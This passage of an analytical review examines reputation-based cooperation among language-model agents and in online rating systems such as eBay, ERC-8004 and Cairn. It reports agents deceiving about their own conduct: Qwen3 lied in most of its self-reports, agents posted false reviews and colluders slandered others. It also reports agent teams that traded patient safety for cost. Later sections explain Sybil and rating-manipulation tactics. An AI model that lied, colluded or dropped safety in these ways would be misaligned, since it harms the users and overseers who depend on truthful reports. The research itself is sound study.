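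Language-model agents allow a new kind of test, in which they pass on reputations in ordinary language and researchers then take the language away to see how much difference it made. But these agents cannot show how reputation or language arose, since they acquired both from people. Lin and colleagues draw the same distinction: they study whether agents can discover reputation-based cooperation through learning alone, whereas experiments with language models test whether already capable agents can coordinate by talking. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation in their own experiments may rest partly on ideas about punishment, politeness and reputation that the models picked up in training.

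### The first experiments

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play the donation game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that each model played only with copies of itself and that the agents could look back only one round. Zhu and colleagues also object that the agents got their information from a central record rather than from one another, and that the game had a fixed length. A known last round removes selfish players' reason to cooperate, so any cooperation in such a game needs another explanation, such as habits learned in training.

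In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Ren, Fu and colleagues describe RepuNet, a system in which agents form reputations for themselves and their peers from direct dealings and gossip, then decide whom to stay connected to. Cooperation survived in all three scenarios they tested. Cooperators clustered together and isolated the agents that exploited them.

RepuNet agents preferred to share positive gossip, whereas the Ju/'hoansi criticised one another far more often than they praised. The difference may arise because developers train their models to be agreeable. The agents could also drop partners, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of gossip from that of partner choice. Zhu and colleagues note that Ren and colleagues started with some altruistic agents, so it is unclear whether purely selfish ones would have begun to cooperate.

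### Strangers who leave messages

Zhu and colleagues designed the Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network, or ALIGN, to work without altruists or a central observer. Nine copies of one language model play the game from their mathematical model, in which no pair meets twice and recipients report publicly on donors. A donor who gives loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. After each decision, the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of up to 150 words. The message goes into a permanent log that every agent can read before its next decision. Donors can read what recipients wrote about them, so these messages are closer to public reviews than to gossip in the narrow sense.

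The researchers told each agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and did not ask it to cooperate. They said the game would go on indefinitely, but stopped it after 36 meetings, when every pair had met. Each agent was a donor only four times per game. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which donors gave, averaged over five runs for each of eight models. The last two columns come from games in which recipients could post only a 0 or a 1.

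| Model | No messages | Written messages | 0 or 1, with an agreed meaning | 0 or 1, with no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 47 | 26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 81 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 56 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 36 | 19 |
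| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 99 | 20 |

Without messages, six of the eight models never gave. With written messages, every model gave at least 60% of the time, and the average across models rose from about 5% to 86%, although the results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen3 varied a good deal between runs.

The two conditions also differed in what the researchers told donors. When recipients could write a message, the researchers told donors that it would stay on record for all future agents to see, and when recipients couldn't, that nobody else would learn what the donor had done. An agent can hardly protect a reputation it doesn't know it has, but instructions like these do point it towards protecting one.

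ALIGN's results were less consistent in other games. In a version where both partners decide at the same time, agents with messages cooperated 65% of the time on average, but Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time. In an investment game, Kimi K2 invested nothing with or without messages. The researchers also set up a market in which six sellers could save money by supplying poor goods and six buyers wrote reviews. Sellers running on DeepSeek's reasoning model supplied high-quality goods 99% of the time with reviews, compared with 11% without. For GPT-4o Mini, the figure rose only from 0% to 13%, and its agents earned no more than they did without reviews.

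### How much do the words add?

When Zhu and colleagues told every agent that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, donors gave 77% of the time on average, compared with 86% when recipients wrote messages. Four models gave less often than with messages, but with only five runs each, none of these four differences is much larger than its standard error. The other four models gave as often or slightly more often. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that 0s and 1s cannot fully replace language.

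Giving fell far more, to 43% on average, when the researchers didn't explain what the digits meant. For o4-mini, it fell from 99% to 20%. In explaining one of its decisions, o4-mini wrote that a donor could expect no future benefit from a signal that nobody had agreed how to interpret.

So it mattered most that writers and readers understood an evaluation in the same way. Models that communicate in English already share that understanding, because they have all learned from human writing what it means to call someone unreliable. But a designer can provide most of it with one sentence in a specification.

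For software, this weakens the claim that reputation depends on language. However, the game requires little language, because there is only one kind of act to report and the program handles identities and delivery, as in the Budapest experiments. Language should matter more when a donor has to explain that she refused someone because he never gives, or when a buyer has to say what was wrong with the goods.

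### Free-riders and liars

The researchers also introduced an agent that always refused to give and never posted anything. The others gave it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. In a second test, two agents refused everyone, praised each other and posted false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two colluders. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking public reports against their own experience.

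These attackers were fairly easy to catch, because they refused everybody and each honest recipient could report the refusal. In Budapest, a student who slandered a rival could still cooperate in the game itself. An agent that gave reliably and lied only about its competitors would be a harder test for ALIGN.

Some agents made false reports even when they had nothing to gain. A recipient running on Gemini praised a donor who had refused, and one running on Qwen3 accused a donor who had given. These errors did not stop cooperation in the main experiments, but giving fell sharply in some models when the researchers let donors post their own account of what they had done alongside the recipient's message. Llama 4 Maverick's giving fell from 94% to 15%, Kimi K2's from 73% to 22%, and Qwen3's from 69% to zero. DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini still gave at least 94% of the time and were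 nearly always truthful.

Qwen3 was truthful about its own actions only 36% of the time. In one explanation, it predicted that the recipient's report would contradict its claim to have given, but judged the lie worthwhile because neither of them had a record yet. Zhu and colleagues present this version of the experiment as further evidence of robustness, since most of the models kept cooperating. But three of the eight largely stopped once they could make excuses. A designer who lets sellers reply to their reviews would be adding the same kind of channel.

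### A much weaker result

Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with other ways of getting agents to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with written reasoning and one without. The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price. The researchers asked each model to maximise its own points.

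In the reputation condition, players met new partners every round and saw what each partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates fully.

| Mechanism | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 |
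| Reputation, fuller history | Players also see how the partner's earlier partners behaved | 0.23 |
| Reputation | Players see a new partner's recent actions | 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan decide for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 |

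In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. The models used reputation badly. They did penalise free-riders, defecting 80% to 100% of the time when a partner had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record. Cooperating therefore let a player avoid a bad reputation, but gave it no advantage over a newcomer.

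The fuller history should have helped, because an agent applying a rule such as standing needs to know who was refused. The lower score may be due to chance, since the uncertainty on each figure is 0.10 or more, but there is no sign that the extra information helped.

Contracts and mediation did best, but unlike reputation, contracts need someone to make players pay what they agreed, and mediation needs players to trust the mediator to follow its plan. In the experiment, the program took care of both. Repetition needs no enforcer, but it works only for partners who meet again.

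Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned most. Scores under repetition, mediation and contracts rose to 0.99 or more. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, so their finding that competition strengthens cooperation does not cover it.

### Why the two results differ

Giving averaged 86% in ALIGN's donation game, while reputation in CoopEval produced less than a third of the possible gain. The experiments differ in many ways at once.

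| | ALIGN, main experiment | CoopEval, reputation |
|---|---|---|
| What a player learns about a stranger | Past partners' judgements | A list of past actions |
| How far back | The whole game | Three rounds |
| Who the strangers are | Copies of the same model | Different models |
| Benefit of cooperating, relative to its cost | 5 | 2 in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Weight of the next round | 0.99 | 0.8 |
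| Names of the actions | "Cooperate" and "defect" | Neutral tags |

In ALIGN's test with digits, a single agreed digit was enough for 77% giving, which counts against the explanation that the results differ from CoopEval's because ALIGN's agents could talk. But a 0 or a 1 still conveyed another agent's judgement, whereas CoopEval's agents had to work out for themselves whether a past defection was selfish or justified. The models may be worse at judging than at acting on other agents' judgements.

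The short memory probably did not limit cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues varied the history that agents saw in the prisoner's dilemma between two and four rounds, and agents cooperated less when they saw more rounds.

Payoffs probably matter more. Nowak and Sigmund's condition, adjusted for the weight of the next round, requires a good reputation to raise an agent's chance of receiving help by about 20 percentage points in ALIGN, but by more than 62 in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. If agents hesitate to reward a good reputation, it could easily raise that chance by 20 points and still fall short of 62.

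Mixed populations make a difference of that size harder to reach. Copies of one model are likely to judge the same act in the same way, so they already have much of the agreement that Kawakatsu and colleagues found gossip has to produce. Different models may disagree, since *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) finds that the rules models use to judge cooperation and defection can vary sharply even within one developer's family. A few models that defect regardless can also make the others more cautious, as Tewolde and colleagues suggest. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of the explanations agents gave under reputation.

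Copies might also cooperate because they recognise one another. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* mentions related work on signals of similarity, which can induce cooperation between models. But Zhu and colleagues did not tell their agents that they were playing with copies, so the copies' advantage more likely comes from similar judgement.

Putting ALIGN's messages into CoopEval's mixed population, with the payoffs unchanged, would help distinguish between these explanations. For now, ALIGN is good evidence that reputation can work among similar agents when they give up little by helping and the rules are clear. Agents on an open network will often be more like CoopEval's, built by different developers and with less to gain from each deal.

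### Does a bad reputation change the agent that has it?

A group can respond to a free-rider's bad reputation by avoiding them, and it gains more if the free-rider then reforms. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) examined both effects in a public goods game. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each agent had 10 points to contribute or keep, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In some versions, agents rated their partners after each round, and the ratings influenced who played with whom. In others, agents discussed what to contribute before deciding.

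Reputation sorted the agents as intended. Those who gave less than their partners got worse ratings, which weakened their ties and made them less likely to start a group later. But reputation hardly changed the agents' behaviour. Low contributors corrected themselves only slightly in the next round, and discussion produced an additional correction more than five times as large. By contrast, the people ostracised in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment contributed much more when they came back.

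The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Fewer than 1% of them were ever excluded, and the researchers' instructions gave each agent a fixed level of cooperativeness, so an agent that stayed stingy was partly following its instructions. The experiment also used four small and fairly old models: GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

Muralidharan and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the agents had norms or only behaved alike, so after each round they privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was acceptable. Over the game, the agents came to agree on both, though less on what was acceptable, and they tended to adjust their next contribution towards the figures they had reported.

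This looks like the beginning of a norm, but asking agents about their expectations also raised their contributions, by 0.6 to 1.4 points depending on the model. The question was the only addition that raised contributions in all four models. Giving agents a reason to state what others should do may therefore be a simpler way to improve cooperation than letting them rate one another, at least with models like these.

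### An individual's record against a group label

In Hales's simulation, one cheater could ruin the reputation of everyone with the same label. Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested what happens when an individual's record conflicts with a group label. Earlier studies of reputation among language models, including Horibe, Itao and Toyokawa's *Emergence of reputation-based cooperation in LLM agents* (2026), looked only at individuals.

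Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them divide points among one another for ten rounds. Each agent then made a series of single decisions, in which it divided ten points between two candidates and could keep some for itself. In one test, Chen wrote the history in advance, so that each group had favoured its own members, but one member of the agent's own group had always been stingy to it and one outsider had always been generous.

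Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy member of their own group. Stronger models can therefore keep an individual's reputation separate from that of the group. In another test, agents on 14 of the 15 models also kept the two separate when a member of their own group was caught cheating. They gave the cheat nothing but treated the rest of the group much as before, so the chain of blame that destroyed the norm in Hales's simulation did not start.

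After agents had watched the groups favour their own members for ten rounds, most models extended that pattern to newcomers they knew only by their group label. This is a problem for any reputation system, because such systems are meant to help agents deal with strangers.

Chen also tested how a group can repair the damage after two members persecute a third. With 14 of 15 models, a public reprimand by the rest of the group restored the victim's attachment to the group better than an apology or the return of the stolen points. The victims forgave the group but not the offenders, and on the stronger models they still gave the offenders almost nothing.

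Prompt wording affected some of these results. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history on GPT-4.1 Mini, but nine stronger models showed the effect under all four wordings Chen tried. Findings from small models tested with a single prompt therefore deserve caution.

### Agents that review one another's work

Many businesses use teams of language-model agents that share a goal. A natural way to keep such a team reliable is to have its members check one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases but set a cost limit that made this impossible, so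 the team had to choose between patient safety and cost.

Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by teams detected sepsis about 59 percentage points less often than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

Mutual criticism did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The gap closed reliably when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's work, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements first.

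Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed a danger outside their own part of the work, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to others. This resembles the second-order free-rider problem, except that the agents were mostly keeping to their assigned tasks, not sparing themselves a burden.

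The experiment shows that letting agents criticise one another is not enough when none of them has the job of acting on the criticism. The Ju/'hoansi managed without anyone in that role, but they had to go on living with the people they criticised. The experiment did not test reputation, because reviewers judged pieces of work, and no agent carried a reputation into its next job or lost partners because of one.

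### Incentives or imitation?

When a language-model agent protects its reputation, it may have worked out that doing so benefits it, or it may be repeating what people in its training data say and do. The difference matters to designers because an agent that responds to incentives should behave well wherever the rules reward good behaviour, while one that imitates may start and stop behaving well for no apparent reason.

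Zhu and colleagues varied the incentives. In theory, selfish agents should never give if they know which round is the last. With these payoffs, they should also never give if they value the next round less than a fifth as much as the present one. The table shows how often the language-model agents gave when recipients could write messages.

| Model | Known last round | Next round worth 0.1 | Next round worth 0.5 | Next round worth 0.99 |
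|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 2% | 1% | 97% | 98% |

DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. GPT-4o Mini gave nearly every time whatever the incentives, so its 99% giving rate in the main experiment is little evidence about the effect of reputation. Llama 4 Maverick followed no obvious pattern. The two DeepSeek rows come from the same model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in one and on in the other. With reasoning on, the model stopped giving in cases where a selfish agent would have no reason to give.

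Even the best results do not fully distinguish responding to incentives from imitating textbooks. Textbooks contain many donation games and prisoner's dilemmas, and a model that had memorised their conclusions would also give at the right times. The researchers told the agents which methods of analysis to use, although both models that followed the theory gave 100% of the time in the indefinite game without this help.

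CoopEval gives more reason for doubt, because it hid the names of the games and actions. Agents usually justified their choices by their own gain, but they evidently did not always follow their incentives. When Tewolde and colleagues raised the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, which makes a good reputation more valuable, agents cooperated less under the reputation mechanism.

Agents that behave like people may not do so for the same reasons. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The closest match, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. But its agents were much more alike than the people were,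 with a standard deviation in individual cooperation rates of 0.07, compared with 0.17 for people, when the network was a grid. The agents also responded differently to what their neighbours had just done.

Developers have since replaced every model tested in the ALIGN and CoopEval experiments and by Muralidharan, Srinivasan and Ferraz de Arruda and their colleagues, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to current agents. Only Chen included models from the latest generation: GPT-6 Astra, which already has a successor, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

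Results from those newer models suggest that agents may also imitate one another. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions when it played with copies of itself. But when Chen showed it an invented history in which each group favoured its own members, it gave its own group 5.6 points more out of 10. Chen concludes that it had been fair because every copy opened with an even split and then saw the others do the same. A population of such agents could cooperate for a long time without a reputation system, but stop after a few bad examples.

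Claude Opus 5.5 was less influenced by bad examples. When its group was generous to outsiders, the model followed suit, but when its group favoured its own members, the model favoured them by only 0.8 points.

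## Reputation systems in online markets and open agent networks

In the experiments with language models, the researchers' software kept track of which agent was which, so no agent could escape a bad record or pose as several agents at once. Strangers on the internet can do both, and online marketplaces have tried to make reputation work despite this since the 1990s. In 2026, developers began trying to do the same with open registries of software agents.

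### Ratings in online marketplaces

After a sale on eBay, the buyer can rate the seller, and the site publishes the total of these ratings. Gossip usually reaches a listener through someone he knows, whose motives he can judge, whereas a shopper sees a total from people he has never met. In the Rome group's terms, that total is only a pooled image. But the shopper doesn't need to know anyone who has dealt with the seller.

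Ratings affect prices, though not by much. In 2006 Paul Resnick and others reported an experiment in which an established eBay dealer sold matched lots of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for the lots under his usual name. One or two negative ratings did not detectably hurt the new names, but other research suggests that bad ratings matter more than good ones. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two early studies in which negative comments lowered prices for at least some kinds of goods, while positive comments had no clear effect. Giardini and colleagues report a similar imbalance in research from 2014.

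Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed eBay sellers over time in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010). A typical seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the market. Sellers also received more negative ratings than usual just before leaving, so some may have already decided to go and stopped protecting a reputation they would soon no longer need.

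Ratings have this influence even though many buyers never leave one. In early eBay data, Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser found that buyers commented on about half of their purchases and fewer than 1% of the comments were negative. Writing a comment takes time and mostly helps other shoppers, so buyers have little reason to write one.

Fear of retaliation also discouraged negative feedback. Sellers could originally rate buyers in return, and Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was deserved. One buyer told them that after a mix-up, the seller sent him a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked him not to post a negative comment. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings for buyers.

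Raters can be too generous even without such pressure. John Horton and Joseph Golden's *Reputation Inflation in an Online Marketplace* (2015) describes a website for hiring freelancers where average public scores rose strongly over the years, more than better work could explain. Employers were more candid when the site also asked them for private feedback, and these private answers better predicted how workers performed later. On eBay, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that the median seller had 100% positive ratings and a seller at the tenth percentile had 98%, so shoppers may mistake one of the site's worst sellers for an excellent one.

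### What a cheap new name costs honest newcomers

Friedman and Resnick illustrate how people shed a bad reputation online with the case of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in a support group. When its members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her, and she joined another.

Their model uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a lone defector earns 2 while the partner loses 1. Partners change every round, and everyone can see what each name has done so far. If players have to keep their names, they can sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who has just cheated. If they can change names freely, a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated like any other newcomer.

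One remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by having them cooperate with established players who sometimes defect anyway. Compared with mutual cooperation, a player who defects gains 1 and the partner loses 2. So if players stay for many rounds, established players need to defect against newcomers about half the time to remove the gain from cheating and then taking a new name. Each of these defections leaves the group worse off, because the newcomer loses more than the established player gains.

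If a share *x* of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff per round is

1 − *x*/(2 − *x*)

instead of 1. The group loses about 5% if players stay for ten rounds on average, and 11% if they stay for five. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers therefore have to pay for the cheats they might be. The 8% that buyers held back from the postcard dealer's new names can be seen as dues of this kind.

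Dues fall most heavily on players who don't stay long, which is a problem for software agents. A company that started a new agent under a new name for every job would pay dues every time.

An entry fee also deters people from changing names, and it wastes nothing if the operator returns the money to the players. But a fee large enough to stop a rich cheat may keep out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary certifies only one name per person for each marketplace or forum, using a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it sign the name without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature also appears on the letter. People can still take part without such a name, but refusing one makes them look suspicious.

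Names that people can change freely still have some value. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that the desire for esteem influences people even when they use pseudonyms. Someone with a good reputation under a pseudonym has a reason to protect it, even if nobody knows who they are. A pseudonym does much less to hold accountable someone with a bad reputation, who can switch to a new name.

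### One party posing as many

A cheat can also use many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A marketplace that can't keep out fake accounts therefore needs to calculate scores in a way those accounts can't exploit.

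Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric scoring function can resist these attacks. A function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings among accounts, not on which accounts they are. Suppose Ann has the highest score in a marketplace, and Dan creates a fake account for every real one and has the fakes rate one another exactly as the real users do. The copy of Ann's account has the same place in the pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric function must give it the same score, and Dan then controls an account tied for first place.

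Functions that calculate trust from one person's point of view can resist fake accounts better. Suppose Carla trusts Ben up to 5 points, and Ben trusts Dan up to 2. If trust can reach Dan's accounts only through these links, they can never receive more than 2 points from Carla, even if he creates a thousand of them and they all praise one another. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which functions based on paths and flows resist such Sybil attacks.

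People treat gossip somewhat like this, giving more weight to a friend's word than to a stranger's. But if each observer calculates a different score, they will disagree, and in the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues disagreement can destroy cooperation. This is a more serious problem for agents that judge one another by whom they refuse to help than for shoppers in a market. A shopper who avoids a seller doesn't usually damage her own reputation, so she can act on her own score without starting a chain of blame.

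Personal scores also leave out honest newcomers whom nobody in Carla's network has met. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) describe a trade-off in decentralised systems between being general, working without trusted parties and resisting Sybil attacks. They aim to tolerate some fake accounts and limit what an attacker gains from them.

Many working systems rely on cruder defences against manipulation. They keep their algorithms secret, avoid high-stakes uses or look for other signs of malicious users, according to *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016). A registry that runs on public code can't keep its algorithm secret.

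### An open registry in its first months

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed such a registry so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, and has separate registries for identities and client feedback. The design includes a third, for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had put it into operation by mid-May.

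Early drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. That rule would have stopped strangers from slandering the agent, but the agent's owner could still have authorised fake clients to praise it. The version containing the rule acknowledges that such Sybil attacks remain possible. The live system dropped the rule, so anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate the agent.

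Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
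| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents were placeholders, and most ratings had no visible connection to a purchase. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer required to pay through x402 in the usual digital dollar. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings.

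The figures for Sybils are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source, directly or through other accounts. Accounts can share a source for innocent reasons, for example when a company funds several accounts for its staff. The flagged reviewers also didn't all inflate scores. For agents that had other ratings too, they typically raised the score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some may have been automated services that score agents in bulk. However, the largest groups reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which independent customers don't do.

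The scores were also easy to manipulate because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and reviewers can enter almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Even if the registry capped each rating at 100, one more perfect rating would lift the median agent above 90. Submitting that rating on Base would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. With payments this small, there was little to steal, and Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether false ratings had caused anyone to lose money.

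Some ratings could not be meaningfully averaged because reviewers used the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and an agent's revenue in dollars. The language models in ALIGN cooperated much less when nobody had told them what a 0 or a 1 meant, and the registry has the same problem on a larger scale.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, proof of purchase, and a limit on the influence of reviewers funded from the same source. Fixed scales would clearly help. A median would stop a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but it fails once dishonest ratings outnumber honest ones, as they may already do on two of the three blockchains. Proof of purchase also offers limited protection, because a seller can pay itself from a second account and lose only the transaction fee. A non-refundable charge that rises with the size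 of the purchase would make this more expensive, but it would also discourage honest customers from leaving ratings.

### Cairn's ratings that fade

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a more carefully designed system that lets agents share what they learn about data sources, software tools and other agents. An agent looks up a tool's score, uses the tool and then submits a rating. Cairn merges small variations in a tool's web address so that ratings of the same tool are grouped together.

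Each rating is a number from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), with written descriptions of the levels in between. The rater also gives it a weight, 1 for direct use or 0.5 for inspecting something without using it, and can add a written explanation. So that agents don't have to write ratings themselves, the researchers made an add-on for the programming tool Claude Code in which a small language model monitors each tool call and writes the rating. This deals well with the marketplace problem that few people bother to report.

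Cairn keeps two totals for each tool, α for good evidence and β for bad, and both start at 1. A rating *s* with weight *w* adds *ws* to α and *w*(1 − *s*) to β. The average rating is then α/(α + β), and the amount of evidence is *n* = α + β − 2. Cairn doesn't report the average directly but moves it towards a neutral ½ when there is little evidence:

confidence = *n*/(*n* + 3)

score = confidence × average + (1 − confidence) × ½

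If a new tool gets one rating of 0, α becomes 1 and β becomes 2. The average is then ⅓ and the confidence is ¼. The score falls only from 0.5 to 0.458, so a single liar can't do much damage, unlike in ERC-8004.

Evidence also loses half its weight every three days. The table applies the formula to a tool that receives ten perfect ratings at once and then no more.

| Days since the ratings | Evidence left | Confidence | Score |
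|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

By day nine, the tool has dropped out of Cairn's recommendations, which require a confidence of at least 0.3. Letting old ratings fade is sensible for online services, since a tool that worked last month may have stopped working. But bad ratings fade just as fast as good ones. After ten ratings of 0, a tool's score is 0.18, and nine days later it is back to 0.44, even if the tool hasn't improved. A cheat may therefore be able to shed a bad score by waiting a week or two, without taking a new name.

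Chard and colleagues tested a slightly more cautious version of the scoring formula in simulations where agents chose one another for tasks and then rated the results. Some agents always gave wrong answers. Others also slandered everyone, colluded by praising only members of their own clique, or used camouflage, behaving well at first and then turning bad.

Cairn identified 95% of the camouflaged agents within the normal length of the simulation and the rest when the simulation ran longer. Once identified, they received little work, so the evidence against them faded. Each time other agents then tried them again, they received new bad ratings but also harmed new victims.

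When agents picked partners at random, Cairn also caught colluding cliques as long as they were a minority. Slanderers barely damaged honest agents' scores while in the minority, but as their share approached half the population, Cairn condemned nearly all the honest agents. In ALIGN, most ordinary agents withstood two colluders among nine, which is consistent with this pattern. None of the simulated attackers opened extra accounts, though. On an open network, a cheat who can easily open many accounts may be able to form a majority alone.

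How well the system detected liars also depended on how agents used the scores. The researchers measured detection with an F1 score, which is 1 when a system catches every liar and accuses nobody else. The F1 score was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores, but only 0.07 when they refused everyone below a fixed threshold. Liars who were refused work received no new ratings, and their old ones faded. The threshold also required some confidence in the score, so it would exclude honest newcomers too. To keep its information current, a group needs some members to risk working with agents that have poor or missing records.

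Outside the simulations, Cairn is online but still small. When the researchers tested its search function, it held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. Given a description of a task, the search ranked the tool an agent had used among its top five results 65% of the time. For tools with mostly bad ratings, the figure was 34%, because descriptions of failures resemble the task less closely. An agent that finds no warning therefore can't conclude that a tool is safe.

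A larger study used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' popularity on the site. This is a reason to be wary of treating upvotes as a measure of trustworthiness, but the ratings came from a model reading comments, not from agents that had relied on the commenters. A second model gave largely similar ratings, but both models could be biased towards the same style of writing.

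### Who should carry an agent's reputation?

All these systems attach ratings to something, and for people the obvious choice is the person. The Ju/'hoansi man who went into exile in the hills was recognisably the same man when the community respected him again. The choice is less obvious for artificial agents, because a company can keep an agent's name while running a thousand copies of it, changing its instructions overnight or replacing its model.

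The running copy, or instance, is the closest equivalent to a person, because it did the work. It is also the easiest to delete and may not last long enough to receive many ratings. Ratings of the underlying model would accumulate much faster and would be informative where copies behave alike. However, a fraudster and an honest shop may use the same model with different instructions. If ratings were attached to the model, the shop would suffer for the fraudster's conduct, much as innocent agents did in Hales's simulation when one member damaged the whole group's reputation.

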